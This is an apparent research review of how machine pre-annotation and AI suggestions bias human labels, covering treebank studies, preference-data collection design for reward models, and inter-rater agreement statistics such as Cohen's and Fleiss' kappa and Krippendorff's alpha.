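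### Three gold standards for the same sentences

Berzak and colleagues designed an experiment that could distinguish them. Their five annotators were MIT students majoring or minoring in linguistics. They had trained for two months and then worked for five months on a treebank of learners' English, where each had annotated about 800 sentences and reviewed about as many. For the experiment, Berzak and colleagues took 360 sentences, about 7,000 words, from essays by upper-intermediate learners. They assigned the five students at random to different jobs for each sentence:

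1. One student annotated the sentence from scratch, and a second reviewed and corrected the result. This produced the human gold standard.
2. A third student corrected the output of the Turbo parser, which produced the Turbo gold.
3. A fourth student corrected the output of the RBG parser, which produced the RBG gold.
4. The fifth student ranked the three versions wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from.

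The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had written the draft. They also had to delete a mark beside each word to accept its labels, which discouraged them from approving the draft passively.

Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three gold standards. The figures are labelled attachment scores.

| Gold standard | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Human gold | 82.29 | 82.05 |
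| Turbo gold | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG gold | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers scored almost the same on the human gold. Each scored about six or seven points higher on the gold made from its own output, where it beat the other parser by 3.9 points on average. This is parser-specific bias, which arose because the reviewers kept many choices peculiar to the parser whose draft they were correcting. Researchers with only the Turbo gold would have concluded that Turbo was clearly the better parser.

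Each parser also scored higher on the gold made from the other parser's output than on the human gold, by 2.5 points on average. RBG wasn't used to produce the Turbo gold, so it must have gained from choices that both parsers made and reviewers accepted. Berzak and colleagues attribute this to parser-shared bias. Testing a different parser from the one that produced the draft doesn't remove the problem, because labels made by correction are likely to favour parsers in general.

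Higher scores don't prove that the labels are worse, because the parsers might have been right where the unaided students had made mistakes. The blind ranking tested this possibility. The judges preferred the human gold's choice of head to the Turbo gold's in 64% of the 444 cases where the two differed, and to the RBG gold's in 61% of 435. They also favoured the human gold on relations and parts of speech, sometimes by smaller margins, though the preference over the RBG gold on parts of speech wasn't statistically significant.

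Quality therefore did fall, but by less than the scores changed. If every ranking was correct, the Turbo gold had about 124 more wrong heads than right ones among the disputed words, a difference equal to 1.8% of all words, while Turbo's unlabelled score, which counts only heads, rose by 4.6 points.

Most of the damage came from choices that only one parser had made. When a reviewer had approved such a choice and the human gold annotation differed, judges preferred the human version 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had made the same choice, judges were almost evenly split on parts of speech and relations, and preferred the human version of heads 58% of the time. Berzak and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a procedure in which people review the words on which several parsers agree and annotate the others from scratch.

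An important limitation of the comparison is that two people worked on each sentence of the human gold, but only one worked on each sentence of the parser-based golds. The experiment shows that a parser was a poor substitute for the first of two annotators, but it doesn't show that one person working alone does better than one person correcting a parser. The Penn team's test was closer to that second comparison.

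In a second experiment, Berzak and colleagues measured how well people agree when they annotate without a parser. Two students annotated each of 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank's standard test section, and two others each reviewed one version. The final versions agreed on 95.65% of parts of speech and had a labelled agreement of 90.33%. Taggers had scored above 97% against the treebank's own tags for more than a decade. A tagger that matches an answer key more often than trained people match each other is not necessarily better at grammar than they are, especially if the answer key began as another tagger's output.

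### A study that found no loss

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They were about to annotate two million words of Czech and wanted to know whether annotators should start from a parser's output. Four annotators worked in fixed pairs on eight texts of 1,250 words. For each text, one pair corrected the parser's output and the other started from scratch. Each pair did both kinds of work across the eight texts, and nobody annotated the same text twice. On some texts, annotators also had automatic checks for broken rules, an existing annotation of the sentences' meaning to consult, or both.

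Without extra help, labelled accuracy was 95.0% for corrected drafts and 94.5% for work from scratch, a difference well within the margin of error. Corrected drafts were slightly more accurate in three of the four set-ups and slightly less in the fourth. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. Without extra help, agreement on relations, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.99 for corrected drafts and 0.96 for work from scratch. Mikulová and colleagues accept that the draft influenced the annotators' judgments and that this may explain the higher agreement, but they conclude that it did not reduce quality.

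Both studies used dependency parsing, so the kind of task doesn't explain why this result differs from that of Berzak and colleagues. The MIT students had months of practice, so lack of training doesn't explain it either. Berzak and colleagues also found the same effects with corrected versions of the sentences, so the difference isn't due to grammatical errors in the learners' essays.

The quality of the parser probably explains some of it. The Czech parser had a labelled score of about 91 in a preliminary check on similar text, and somewhat less in the experiment because the project had changed some of its rules. The English parsers scored about 82. If annotators never spoil a correct label, then:

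error rate after correction = parser's error rate × share of its errors that the annotator misses

Suppose an annotator working from scratch gets 5.5% of words wrong, as in the Czech study. If the parser gets 10% of words wrong, correcting its draft gives worse labels than working from scratch only when the annotator misses more than 55% of its errors. If the parser gets 18% wrong, correcting gives worse labels when the annotator misses more than 31%. An annotator who misses 40% of the errors would therefore do better correcting the first draft than working from scratch, but worse correcting the second.

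The share of errors that people miss also depends on the draft. In Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff's *Pre-annotation Matters*, a study of an Alsatian dialect, annotators adapted their effort to how good they thought the draft was. This should help them catch errors in a visibly bad draft, but not in one that looks better than it is.

A gold standard derived from machine output can also penalise annotators for disagreeing with the machine, even when they are right. In the Czech study, the guideline writers compared all four versions of each text and settled the differences. Two of the versions started from the same parse, so if both annotators missed a parser error, the guideline writers saw two people apparently agreeing on it. Berzak and colleagues created their human gold standard without using parsers. Fort and Sagot used the Penn Treebank, itself corrected machine output, and judged that their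 better annotator's unaided tags were more accurate than the treebank's.

The studies also compared different amounts of human work. Mikulová and colleagues compared one person correcting a draft with one person starting from scratch, whereas a second person reviewed the human gold annotations in the English study. Both results can be true, because correcting a good parser's output may be as accurate as one person annotating from scratch but less accurate than annotation with a second person's review.

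The main harm that Berzak and colleagues found was to the comparison between parsers, and Mikulová and colleagues didn't test for it. Labels that are 95% accurate can still cause this harm, because if two parsers are close in quality, a few per cent of labels biased towards one of them are enough to determine which scores higher.

### What carries over to preference labels

The warning about evaluation applies most directly to preference labels. The developers of Seed1.5-VL had reward models rank responses before people ranked them. Testing those reward models on the resulting labels would be like scoring the Turbo parser on the Turbo gold. Their scores would probably be too high, as would those of other reward models that rank responses similarly. Developers who use machine drafts to collect training labels should therefore collect their test labels from raters who haven't seen a draft.

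The time saved by correcting machine drafts probably doesn't carry over to preference labels. An annotator who tags by hand has to enter a code for every word, and a draft removes most of that work. A preference label takes one click after what may be several minutes of reading. Filling in the choice beforehand can't save much of that time unless the rater reads less, so a large saving would be a reason to worry about the labels.

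A bigger difference is that the students who ranked two analyses of a sentence could refer to guidelines that specify which word is the head. Some preference tasks also have a standard to check against. Sun and colleagues gave their raters the correct answer, and in a task like that an experimenter can count the errors that a machine suggestion causes or prevents. But when raters choose the poem they like better, there is no correct answer, so a blind judge who ranked the aided and unaided labels would only add another preference.

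An experimenter can still measure how a suggestion influences such a task by showing it to a random half of the raters. Suppose that 50% of unaided raters choose poem A, and 65% do when a program recommends it. Whether the suggestion has made the labels worse depends on what the developer wants. The whole shift is error if the developer wants to know what people like without advice. But if the developer thinks the recommendation helps people notice something about the poem, some of the shift may be improvement, and a treebank experiment can't measure how much.

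Preference raters may also be easier to influence than these annotators were, because someone who forms a preference while answering has no rule to check the suggestion against. Fort and Sagot cite a study of Hindi and Bangla in which untrained annotators followed the machine's draft more than trained ones did. This evidence doesn't establish how large the effect is on preference labels. Measuring that requires experiments with language-model suggestions.

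The hybrid procedure seems especially risky without guidelines. When two parsers agree on the head of a word, judges can use guidelines to check whether the parsers tend to be right. Two reward models, however, may agree on a response because both favour length. If a developer let raters quickly confirm the pairs on which the models agreed, that bias could pass into the labels with very little human scrutiny.

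The Penn Treebank's software stored the machine's tag next to the human correction, a practice developers can copy for any task. A preference dataset that stored each suggestion beside the final choice would let users count how often raters overruled the program. If some raters also labelled a random sample of the same pairs without suggestions, users could estimate how many of the accepted suggestions raters would have chosen anyway.

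## Deciding whether raters see a machine's suggestion

A developer who collects preference labels can show raters an LLM judge's verdict, a critique or a fact-check, or show them no suggestion at all. The treebank experiments don't establish how strongly a suggestion would influence a preference label, and randomized tests on preference tasks seem to be rare. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people labelled themes in conversations, checked facts, verified figures in tables or scored translations. Participants adopted many of a program's suggestions, but it is less clear how often this made their labels more accurate.

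### What a shared suggestion does to agreement

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A when they work unaided. A program then recommends B to all of them, and 60% of raters adopt its recommendation. The other 40% still choose for themselves, and 60% of those choose A, so support for A falls to 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%.

Two raters agree if they both choose A or both choose B:

- Without the suggestion: 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%
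- With the suggestion: 0.24² + 0.76² = 64%

Five unaided raters would choose A by majority vote 68% of the time, but five raters who saw the suggestion would do so only 9% of the time.

Agreement would also have risen if the program had recommended A. Support for A would then be 84%, and two raters would agree 73% of the time. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show whether the suggestion was good. Recommending B raised the share of correct labels from 40% to 76% if B is the better response, but cut it from 60% to 24% if A is better.

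A developer can measure adoption by randomizing the suggestion. If p is the unaided support for A and a is the share of raters who adopt any suggestion, then:

support for A when the program recommends A = p(1 − a) + a

support for A when the program recommends B = p(1 − a)

The difference between the two is a, which in this example is 84 − 24 = 60 percentage points. The calculation assumes that raters adopt either suggestion equally readily, which is unlikely if one response is visibly bad. Raters who see no suggestion provide a check, because the model predicts that 24% / 0.4 = 60% of them will choose A.

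### GPT-4's suggestions in a theme-labelling task

Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT measured adoption in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The task was theme labelling, not choosing between responses. Annotators read short excerpts from group conversations and ticked every theme that applied. The main set had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about vaccines and community support during the pandemic, with 20 possible labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt in each of four conditions, and nobody took part in more than one:

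- The control group saw no suggestions.
- One group saw GPT-4's labels in a line of text below the excerpt, headed "Suggested tags".
- Another group saw the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI".
- The last group found GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also applied. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

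| Annotators who had to apply the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

How the tags were presented made little difference to the majority labels. Telling annotators that the tags came from AI didn't noticeably reduce how often they adopted them, and annotators rated the suggestions about equally helpful in every format. Highlighting did make unanimous agreement with GPT-4 more common, at 38%.

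The suggestions also raised GPT-4's apparent performance. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. When they repeated this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Parsers also scored higher when researchers tested them on corrected versions of their own output. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other (0.62) better than either matched the unaided annotators, so a test set made with one model's suggestions might inflate the other's score too.

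The suggestions could also have changed what a researcher concluded from the conversations. Unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, which made it the rarest personal motive for vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's text suggestions applied it to 19, which tied it for second most common.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 78 or 79 with text suggestions and 66 with highlighted labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions for each excerpt. Assisted annotators felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as the control group. Those checks were easy, so only people who had badly misunderstood the task would have failed them.

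The experiment shows that people adopted the suggestions, but not that their labels got worse. It had no independent answer key, and the majority vote of unaided annotators isn't a dependable substitute, because their agreement in a pilot was only low to medium. GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that people had overlooked. The annotators were also crowdworkers, and specialists might have adopted fewer of the suggestions.

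Suggestions can influence a project before labelling begins. Schroeder and colleagues cite *The LLM Effect* (2024), in which Choi and colleagues had analysts list the topics in a body of text. Analysts who had seen a language model's topics produced different lists from those who hadn't. Similarly, a developer who asks a model to draft the criteria for a preference guideline may anchor every label that follows, even if raters never see a suggestion.

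### Wrong suggestions accepted and right ones rejected

Where the right answer is known, an experimenter can count the mistakes people make when they review suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, and measured two kinds of error:

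- Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepts.
- Overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that a person rejects.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so undercorrection rose and overcorrection fell. The paper describes this as reduced engagement, but these participants were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), and a regression with further controls found no difference in accuracy. How much each kind of error affects average accuracy depends on how often the program is wrong. If 90% of its suggestions were right, a one-point change in overcorrection would affect average accuracy nine times as much as a one-point change in undercorrection. Average accuracy can then hide undercorrection, even though developers want people to review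 suggestions mainly to catch the 10% that are wrong.

A preference form can have the same imbalance if raters can accept the suggested winner with one click but must write a reason to overrule it. Some will then accept it to save effort. Asking for a reason with every choice, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, would remove this incentive.

Beck and colleagues also showed people three tables before the seven that counted. The suggestions on these opening tables were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people treated later suggestions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% didn't help either.

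Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views rejected more of both the wrong and the right suggestions, and were more accurate overall. It would be premature to recruit only sceptics, because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random. Also, four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which favoured people inclined to reject them. The same inclination could lower accuracy if most suggestions were right.

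People caught 82% of wrong digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors they could recognize only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Preference raters might similarly notice when a program recommends a garbled response but miss a recommendation based on a misreading of the guidelines.

Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions. It therefore shows how people review them, but not whether they would have done better without any.

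### Separating accuracy from adoption

Suppose that unaided raters are right with probability u, the program is right with probability s, and raters adopt its suggestion with probability a whether or not it is right. Then:

accuracy with the suggestion = (1 − a)u + as

The suggestion helps only if s is greater than u, that is, if the program is more accurate than the raters. In that case, accuracy is highest when raters always adopt the suggestion, and the developer might as well use the program alone. Human review then improves on the program only if raters adopt right suggestions more often than wrong ones. To test for this, researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong suggestions.

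Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's suggestions on questions about specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. They selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, had low confidence, and gave people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the questions held back for testing, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Since the model was right 37.7% of the time, about two-thirds of the overall gain came from questions it had already answered correctly. People with the model's help were barely more accurate than the model alone.

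*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed comparison of what to show raters. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. A fact-checking program searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers assigned raters to ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed each group a different part of this output or none of it. They focused on 280 sentences for which the program's confidence was low. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

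| What raters saw | Accuracy where the program was right | Accuracy where the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the program | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with nothing |

Only the display of search results and quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. Adding the program's reasoning and verdict helped more when the program was right but misled raters when it was wrong, even though the interface had warned them in several places that the program could be mistaken. The gain of about 15 points on the right verdicts amounted to about 9 points across all 280 sentences, and a loss of about 22 points on the wrong verdicts would cancel it.

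Showing raters only the program's verdict caused no statistically clear harm. A "debate" display, in which the program argued for both verdicts, neither helped nor hurt. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored it.

These results changed as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy across the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the program's full output with its confidence score significantly reduced accuracy. A developer who tests a form of assistance only once, on new raters, may therefore keep using it after it starts to reduce accuracy.

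Preference labels could show the same pattern when the choice depends on a fact. If an LLM judge explains at length why B is better, raters may find the explanation easier to follow than the responses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

### Marking errors instead of naming a winner

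A critique points out faults and leaves the overall judgment to the rater. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested something similar with 21 professional translators. A program based on GPT-4 marked possible errors in English-to-German translations. The translators corrected the marks and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. Scoring single translations differs from preference labelling, but it is closer to it than labelling themes is.

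Translators marked 1.63 errors per segment with the program's help, compared with 0.45 without it. The program had marked 1.51. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, and translators agreed more with each other. The time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. Zouhar and colleagues take the higher agreement as a sign of higher quality, but seeing the same marks could alone have made translators agree more.

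Their attention checks are better evidence. They inserted nonsense into some translations and made sure the program left it unmarked. Translators with the program's help marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without it, so the existing marks hadn't stopped them reading the rest. But they were less likely to score the damaged translation below the intact one, doing so in 76% of cases, compared with 86% without the program.

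Showing raters a program's critique can skew their comparison of two responses if the program finds faults more easily in one kind of response than another. A long response, for instance, contains more claims to criticize, so a critique may list more faults in it even when it is the better answer. If critiques lowered both responses' scores equally, the comparison wouldn't change.

### When assistance is worth the risk

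The case for showing raters a machine's suggestion starts from the errors they make without one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to critique code. The models caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review the code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

Unaided raters can also share an error, such as a bug that they all overlook. A good critique can correct it but may introduce another. McAleese and colleagues found that the critic models sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with the critics caught about as many bugs as the critics did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they were doing more than adopting the critiques they saw.

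Machine critiques suit code because a rater can check a reported bug by reading the relevant lines or running a test. Raters can also check a claim that a date is wrong or a source is misquoted, but a critique that calls a poem "sentimental" gives them nothing to check.

Assistance also requires a program whose mistakes differ from those of the raters and of the model that wrote the responses. Xu and colleagues point out that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. If a model critiques its own response, the critique may repeat the false belief that caused an error in the response, so that the rater sees the error apparently confirmed.

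Even a good program can add little if raters review the wrong items. Jain and colleagues cite a review which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone, and that people find it harder to add value when the AI is more accurate than they are. To avoid this, they gave people only the sentences on which the program's confidence was low. The raters had quotations to help them, and their majority vote on those sentences was right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the program's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the program alone.

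### The choices open to a designer

A developer can combine several of the options below.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | The program can't anchor the rater | Raters may all miss the same error |
| Suggestion after the rater commits | Records the rater's first choice | Takes longer, and may affect later pairs |
| Disclosure of the source | Raters know that a program made the suggestion | Barely changed adoption in theme labelling |
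| Evidence without a verdict | Gives raters facts to check | The selection of evidence can favour one response |
| Unaided control group | Measures how far the suggestion moves labels | Doesn't correct the labels it moved |

Some raters will consult a chatbot even if the project doesn't offer one. Zouhar and colleagues cite a study in which up to 46% of crowdworkers used language models for a summarization task. They suggest official assistance could reduce this hidden use. The developer would at least know what most raters had seen, whereas an unenforced ban produces an unknown mixture of aided and unaided labels.

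Developers should tell raters where a suggestion came from, because raters are entitled to know, but shouldn't count on this to reduce anchoring. There is better support for showing raters evidence without a verdict, at least for factual questions and inexperienced raters. A developer could limit the influence of which evidence the program selects by requiring it to check the same number of claims in each response and show every result, including the claims it confirmed.

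A control group of unaided raters can be small compared with a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs. Suppose that unaided raters choose the response the program favours in 60% of pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% among assisted raters at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 350 labels from each group, with one label per pair. Detecting a rise to 65% takes about 1,500 from each. The developer should assign raters to the groups at random and repeat the comparison during the project, since Jain and colleagues found that the effect of assistance changed with practice.

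For questions of taste, the best default is to show raters no suggestion, because it would add no facts. For factual comparisons, a developer can ask raters for a first choice, then show them evidence and let them revise it.

### Commitment first in PrivacyAlign

One published preference dataset follows this order. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on how AI agents handle private information when they send emails and other messages for a user. The dataset has 1,350 pairs of responses and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. People judged only pairs in which language models had already agreed that at least one response leaked something sensitive.

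For each pair, the rater works through these steps:

1. Read the scenario, the user's instruction and the two messages.
2. Mark whether each message leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant.
3. Choose a message, with the options of a slight preference or a tie, and explain the choice in at least 12 words.
4. Submit these answers.
5. Read an AI-generated comparison, which lists the information in each message and notes what appears in only one of them.
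6. Revise any of the answers, or leave them as they are.

Tamber and colleagues used the model's comparison to help raters catch something they overlooked in two long messages. They didn't ask the model to judge privacy or relevance. In the interface, they told raters that the comparison might be wrong and encouraged them to disagree with it.

Jain and colleagues cite work in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it, which gives some support for the order of the steps. But some raters may easily give up a choice they have already recorded, since the raters in *Aligning to Illusions* missed 91% of the secret swaps of their choices.

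A comparison without a verdict can still influence raters through what it lists. In one example, raters compare two versions of an email from a healthcare administrator to a school about a boy's eyesight, and both mention the family's money troubles. The AI comparison lists the mother's job loss as a separate item. A rater who skimmed past that detail may now correct a real oversight. Another rater, who noticed it and thought it harmless, may give it more weight after seeing it in the list.

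The protocol also protects the first pair better than later ones. Each rater judged six pairs and could see a comparison after each. After seeing what the model picks out in one pair, a rater might look for the same things in the next before committing to a choice. Comparing initial choices on the first pair with those on later pairs would show whether this happens, if raters see the pairs in random order.

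Because raters answer before and after the comparison, Tamber and colleagues could report how often people changed their minds and in which direction. Neither the paper's description of the protocol nor its appendix on the interface gives a revision rate. Without one, we can't tell whether the comparison corrected many oversights, moved raters towards the model's view of what mattered, or had almost no effect. A high rate alone wouldn't settle this, but the written explanations could help. For example, a rater who switches after noticing a leaked bank balance can name it, and anyone can check whether it is in the message.

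## Measuring agreement between raters

PrivacyAlign's raters answered several questions about each pair of messages. Two raters agreed 78.1% of the time on which message was better, and 75.8% of the time on whether a given message omitted something relevant. Tamber and colleagues also report agreement corrected for chance, which was 0.606 for preferences and 0.120 for omissions. Although the raw percentages are similar, the corrected figures suggest that raters agree fairly well about preferences and hardly at all about omissions.

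### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that two raters reached, p_o, with the agreement they would reach by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the results gives p_e, the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

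Raters marked 16.5% of the PrivacyAlign messages as omitting something. Two raters marking at random at that rate would both mark a message 2.7% of the time (0.165²) and both leave it unmarked 69.7% of the time (0.835²), so chance agreement is about 72.4%. Raw agreement was 75.8%, which gives a kappa of (0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724), or about 0.12. When raters choose between two responses and each wins half the time, chance agreement is only 50%. Raw agreement of 71.4%, though lower, then gives a higher kappa of (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.43.

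Tamber and colleagues say that the low kappa for omissions largely reflects how rare the marks were. Rare marks do lower kappa, but the raters also disagreed about which messages to mark. If they disagreed on 24.2% of messages and each marked 16.5%, both marked only about 4.4%. When one rater marked an omission, another marked the same message about 27% of the time, compared with 16.5% by chance. The same calculation for leaks of sensitive information gives about 81%. Tamber and colleagues offer a good explanation for the difference. Raters couldn't see the long record of what the agent had looked up, so they judged omissions mostly by what the other message included.

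When nearly every label is the same, kappa can be low or undefined even if raters almost always agree. In the validation of *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when a chatbot should use a remembered preference, two raters agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments. Chance agreement was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. On another question, both raters gave every item the same label, so kappa was undefined because its formula became zero divided by zero.

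One response is to use prevalence-adjusted kappa, which *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports alongside ordinary kappa and raw agreement. For two labels it equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement, so it would be 0.52 for the PrivacyAlign omissions. But this only puts raw agreement on another scale, as if both labels were equally common. Reporting agreement on each label separately, like the 27% above, is more informative.

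### More raters, ordered grades and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several raters. If n raters label each item and n_j of them give it label j, the agreement on that item is:

P = Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With three raters, P for an item is 1 if all agree, 1/3 if they split two to one, and 0 if they give three different labels. The average of P over all items replaces p_o. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all raters' labels combined.

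Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of machine-written research reports. The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If they split two to one on the rest, average pairwise agreement is 0.578 + 0.422/3, or 71.9%, close to the reported 71.4%. The reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.428 is almost exactly what the formula gives for a balanced two-way choice with 71.4% agreement.

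With two raters, Fleiss' kappa equals Cohen's only if both raters choose each label at the same rate, a condition *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) omits when it describes the two measures as equivalent. If one rater chooses A 70% of the time and the other 50%, and they agree on 70% of pairs, Cohen's kappa is 0.40 and Fleiss' is 0.375.

Neither statistic distinguishes a small disagreement from a large one. Weighted kappa does, by giving each combination of labels a penalty w:

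κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij o_ij / Σ w_ij e_ij

Here o_ij is the share of items to which the first rater gives label i and the second gives label j, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. The penalty is zero for identical labels. Linear weights count the steps between two grades, and quadratic weights square that number, so with quadratic weights a two-step disagreement gets four times the penalty of a one-step disagreement.

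Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the four:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two labels on the same item, and D_e is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses a distance measure that suits the rating scale. Items may have different numbers of labels, and only those with a single label are excluded.

| Statistic | Raters | Labels | If some labels are missing |
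|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Unordered | Uses only items that both labelled |
| Weighted kappa | The same two throughout | Ordered | Uses only items that both labelled |
| Fleiss' kappa | A fixed number per item, who may be different people | Unordered | Standard formula doesn't apply |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Unordered, ordered or numerical | Uses every item with two or more labels |

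Researchers use the names of agreement statistics loosely. Tamber and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, but each person labelled only six pairs, so no two raters both labelled the whole dataset. They presumably pooled all the pairs of labels on the same item. Alpha is the natural choice for data like theirs, with two to six raters per pair.

### How the treatment of ties changes the result

Suppose that two raters label 100 pairs as A, B or a tie. They both choose A on 30, both choose B on 30 and both declare a tie on 10. On 20 pairs one declares a tie and the other picks a winner, and on the last 10 they pick opposite winners. Each rater uses A for 40 pairs, B for 40 and a tie for 20. There are at least four defensible ways to report this:

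| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A separate label | 70% | 0.53 |
| Halfway between A and B, linear weights | 70% | 0.58 |
| Halfway between A and B, quadratic weights | 70% | 0.63 |
| Leave out any pair that either rater called a tie | 86% | 0.71 |

The last row gives the agreement rate for only those pairs on which both raters saw a winner. This rate suits a developer who will discard ties before training, but it excludes the 20 pairs on which one rater saw a difference and the other didn't.

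Published results also vary with the statistic used. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared responses in 400 pairs from dementia-care dialogues. For the same labels, Fleiss' kappa, which ignores the order of the labels, was 0.52, and alpha, which uses it, was 0.59.

Kappa also depends on the number of labels. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) had three raters choose among four labels, two of them kinds of tie, for each of 100 comparisons. All three raters agreed on 70 items and gave three different labels on five, so average pairwise agreement was about 78.3%, nearly the same as for PrivacyAlign preferences. Yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, compared with 0.606 for PrivacyAlign. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 25% with the four labels and 44% in PrivacyAlign, where ties seem to have been rare. With two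 equally common labels and no ties, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.56.

### Figures reported for preference data

The early RLHF projects mostly reported agreement as raw percentages. *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reported that OpenAI researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons between summaries, and with the hired labellers on 77%. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group. The figure of about 63% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data measures agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers themselves.

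More recent projects usually report a statistic corrected for chance agreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels for two public datasets that had previously released only combined labels, and reported quadratic weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had three computer science undergraduates choose between research proposals written by language models, and found an alpha of 0.238.

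| Data | What raters compared | Raters | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Researchers | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to instructions | Labellers for the training data | 72.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Chatbot replies | Researchers against crowdworkers | About 63% |
| HelpSteer2, from Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot replies, each scored from 1 to 5 | 3–5 per pair | Weighted κ 0.389 |
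| MultiPref, from Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot replies, with ties and strength | 4 per pair | Weighted κ 0.268 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Chatbot replies, six grades | 3–5 per pair | Weighted κ 0.89 after filtering |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Long answers, ties discouraged | 4 per pair | Fleiss' κ 0.47 |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports | 3 of 16 experts per pair | 71.4%, Fleiss' κ 0.428 |
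| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Dementia-care dialogue | 3 per pair | Fleiss' κ 0.52, α 0.59 |
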